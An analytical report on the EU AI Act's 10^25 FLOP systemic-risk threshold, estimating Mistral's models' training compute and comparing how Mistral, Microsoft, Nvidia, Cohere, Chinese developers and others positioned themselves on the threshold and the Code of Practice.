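Mistral Large 2 is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, so it would pass 10^25 FLOP after training on about 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 at around the same time. Mistral could plausibly have used that much too, but it has not published its token count.

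Mistral's disclosure did not improve with its next model, Mistral Medium 3. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the model zero points for training compute, training time and hardware. The report quotes Mistral's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

Mistral disclosed that it trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about 96 days to perform 10^25 operations. The time would range from 193 days at 20% utilisation to 64 days at 60%, the limits of the typical range. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model crossed the threshold without knowing how long the run lasted.

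Large 3's size does not show whether it crossed the threshold either. The model uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the training data as undisclosed.

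Large 4 is the first for which Mistral has given both a chip count and a rough duration. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, training took about two months on 4,000 chips. Mistral gives the number as 3,800. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format, so at 40% utilisation the total is:

3,800 × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

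At 20% utilisation, the model's training compute would be 9.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. At 60% utilisation, with 8-bit numbers throughout, it would be almost 6 × 10^25. Most of this range is above the threshold, but all of it is below 10^26, so raising the threshold tenfold would take the model out of the presumption of systemic risk.

There is reason to be cautious about the figure of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so it would have to train on a lot of text, about 68 trillion tokens, to use that much compute. Either the chips were less busy than assumed in the calculation, or a good part of the compute went into generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

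Mistral also kept training the model after its first release. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and released the parameters at the end of the month, after what it described as "three weeks of additional reinforcement learning". Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used for this training counts towards the same model's total. If all 3,800 chips had worked on it at only 10% utilisation, they would have added about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That would have put a model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the preview above the threshold by the time its parameters were released. The true addition may be smaller, because Mistral was also using those data centres to serve the preview.

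### What Mistral has said about the rule

Mistral does not appear to have stated publicly whether any of its models exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and any notification it has sent to the Commission is not public. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, a Reuters article from July 2025, names Mistral alongside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but in a sentence that covers both models with systemic risk and other foundation models, so it does not show which group Mistral was in.

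Mistral's main public demand in 2025 was for more time. It joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and others in an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*. It signed the Code of Practice in the same month, which is consistent with the letter because a company can want a delay and still choose the easiest way to comply if it does not get one. A two-year pause would have helped Mistral more than a higher threshold, because it would have suspended the basic duties as well.

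Mistral came closest to discussing the threshold in a policy playbook published no earlier than December 2025. Under one of the playbook's 22 measures, a general simplification of EU digital law, Mistral asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose AI". It proposes no number and does not explain what is wrong with the present one. The EU already has a defined threshold, so Mistral might have wanted a higher figure, additional criteria or clearer guidance.

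Mistral wanted model developers to have access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision. It also wanted new rules to apply only once the relevant standards and guidelines were available. That condition would have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, because the harmonised standards were not ready when those duties began.

Elsewhere in the playbook, Mistral proposes its own compute threshold. Companies training models in the EU would have to use certified European infrastructure for any run above "a defined compute threshold", particularly for the public sector and critical uses. Mistral sells such infrastructure. It also wants AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million to submit environmental assessments before they can win public contracts, a limit that probably exempted Mistral at the time.

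These proposals are consistent with Arthur Mensch's 2023 argument that the law should regulate applications instead of models. Requiring local data centres is industrial policy, and it does not depend on whether compute predicts danger. But the proposals suggest that Mistral considers training compute measurable enough to base a legal duty on.

Some of the evidence that Mistral wanted a higher threshold is indirect. France asked for an update to the threshold in January 2025, and Bertuzzi and Comte report that its economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral. But they mention this to explain a split within the French government over copyright, and do not link it to the threshold. Mensch's known contacts with the Commission provide no stronger evidence. Comte and Crofts report that when he met Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, one 24 February, they discussed competition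 with the largest cloud companies.

### Mistral's prospects under the current rule

If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral could try to rebut the presumption, but its marketing would make that awkward. Mistral has said the model ranks in the top five worldwide on an index of cybersecurity skills by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It also reported a score of 82% on a test of reproducing and fixing real software flaws, the highest of any model. The Commission would probably cite such claims if Mistral argued that its model was not among the most advanced.

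Some evidence would support Mistral. Several closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused the task, so the ranking partly reflects their safety rules. In blind comparisons of coding answers, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over Large 4 in 78% of cases. By the end of October, two Chinese open-weight models had scored higher than Large 4 on Mistral's own chart of the cybersecurity index, with 56% and 57% against 51%.

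Mistral was already doing some of the work the stricter tier requires. Before releasing the model's parameters, it let cybersecurity specialists and state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. It later reported that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. Complying with the stricter tier may therefore add less cost for Mistral than it would have in 2023, although formal risk reports, incident reporting and protecting its data centres would still take staff and money.

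Mistral's choice of licence also affects how many duties crossing the threshold would add. It released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence of the kind the Act's open-source exemption is meant for. Large 4 was due to have a custom licence. If its terms restrict use, the model would not qualify for the exemption even below the threshold, so crossing it would add only the systemic-risk duties.

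A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might not help Mistral for long. *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets out Mistral's plan for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. That would power about 500,000 chips, assuming two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. A tenth of them, running for two months at the speed and utilisation assumed in the estimate for Large 4, would do about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Much of the capacity is for customers, but Mistral told Franzen that it plans larger models.

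### Aleph Alpha, Cohere and other smaller developers

The German company Aleph Alpha moved from competing on language models to selling software that helps customers use AI models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business. A model the company released in August 2024 had seven billion parameters and would have needed more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The threshold was therefore not what held Aleph Alpha back, but the company still signed the Code.

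Cohere's 2024 policy paper objected to compute thresholds altogether, although none of the company's models is among the 33 that Epoch AI identified above 10^25. Cohere also signed the Code. Its position below the threshold does not clearly explain its objection. As a Canadian company selling mainly to businesses, it might have expected to reach the threshold later, but it would also have benefited from a rule that placed heavier duties on its larger rivals.

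Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 340B model with about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to the threshold for the company to gain from a higher one. It also sells hardware to companies above and below the threshold. Nvidia has made no known public statement on the EU threshold and had not signed the Code as of August 2025.

Amazon and IBM signed the Code but do not appear to have publicly proposed a different threshold. Epoch AI lists no model above 10^25 FLOP from either company, but this is weak evidence that they have none, because Epoch AI looked only briefly at most companies outside a group of seven. Amazon helped fund the paper by Meyers and colleagues, which criticizes the compute test, but the funding does not show that Amazon shares that criticism.

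### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Chinese developers whose models fall below the threshold have the clearest interest in keeping it unchanged. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B avoided the automatic duties under the compute test, but a capability test could impose those duties on such models. Neither company is known to have commented publicly on the rule or was listed as a signatory to the Code in August 2025.

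Self-interest would explain their silence, but there may also be other reasons. Both companies release models that anyone can download, and their main market is outside the EU. Criticising the law might have attracted regulators' attention with little chance of changing it.

Alibaba was also closer to the threshold than its public profile suggested. Qwen-2.5 72B would have reached it with another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training, about a quarter of what the model had already used. Alibaba has since released newer models, including Qwen 3.8 Max, but there is no reliable public figure for that model's training compute.

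### The positions side by side

The table lists one model per company, with compute in units of 10^25 FLOP. "Published" means the developer released the total, "calculated" means the figure was derived from disclosed details, and the remaining figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows which companies had signed the Code by August 2025.

| Firm | Model and compute | Compute as a proxy | The EU number | Code |
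|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3: 46 | No public statement found | No public statement found | Safety and security chapter only |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 15 (speculative) | Would combine it with cost, revenue, spending and tests | No public statement found | Signed |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 6.4 | Proposed perplexity for voluntary limits | No public statement found | Signed |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 | Preferred performance tests in 2023 | No public statement found | Signed |
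| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 (published) | No public statement found | No public statement found | Refused |
| Mistral | Large 4: about 2 (calculated) | Opposed regulating models in 2023 | Wants thresholds "defined" | Signed |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B: 1.8 (calculated) | No public statement found | No public statement found | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Phi-4: far below 1 | Accepts it for now, with an optional capability test | Raise to 10^26 | Signed |
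| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B: 0.79 (calculated) | No public statement found | No public statement found | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | R1: 0.39 (calculated) | No public statement found | No public statement found | Not listed |
| Cohere | None known above 1 | Rejects fixed compute thresholds | No public statement found | Signed |
| Amazon | None known above 1 | No public statement found | No public statement found | Signed |
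| IBM | None known above 1 | No public statement found | No public statement found | Signed |
| Aleph Alpha | Far below 1 | No public statement found | No public statement found | Signed |

### Does self-interest explain the pattern?

Microsoft is the only company known to have asked for a specific higher threshold. Based on public evidence as of June 2025, it had no model of its own near the Act's threshold, which seems to be evidence against the idea that companies lobby for thresholds that suit their models.

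That changed two months later, in August 2025, when Microsoft introduced MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips pass 10^25 operations in about 19 days and 10^26 in a little over six months. Microsoft did not publish the model's training compute, but it was probably between those two figures. When Microsoft asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26, it may well have been preparing a model that the change would exempt.

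Microsoft asked for capability tests as well as a higher threshold, and called the tests the better measure. A wish to exempt its next model doesn't fully explain this, since the higher threshold would have been enough. Microsoft also hosts other companies' models, so it had a separate interest in who counts as a provider. It wanted platforms and developers to be able to settle that by contract, with the developer responsible for the model duties. That would have protected its cloud business at any threshold.

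Among the companies far above the line, Google's 2023 position fits the explanation best. OpenAI also favours another measure, but for a different purpose. Anthropic's position fits poorly, since every criterion it suggested would have kept it regulated. It could still have had commercial reasons, because rules that bind all large developers stop rivals from saving money on safety. Its public statements are consistent with both that motive and a sincere concern about risk.

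There is too little evidence to judge how companies near the line positioned themselves. Mistral's request is ambiguous, and Nvidia and Meta appear to have made none. In April 2026, Bertuzzi attributed the pressure for an update to experts and EU governments. Companies may have pressed governments privately, or left the matter to trade bodies such as Bitkom, whose papers do not show which members wanted what.

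The public record is also uneven. Microsoft's paper is available because Germany requires registered lobbyists to upload written statements on legislation. A company that made the same request in a Brussels meeting might have left only a calendar entry, so the lack of a published statement is weak evidence of what a company wanted.

The companies may also have stayed silent because raising the threshold would not have removed their copyright duties. Google and xAI both publicly objected to the Code's treatment of copyright, and those duties apply to general-purpose models above and below 10^25 FLOP.
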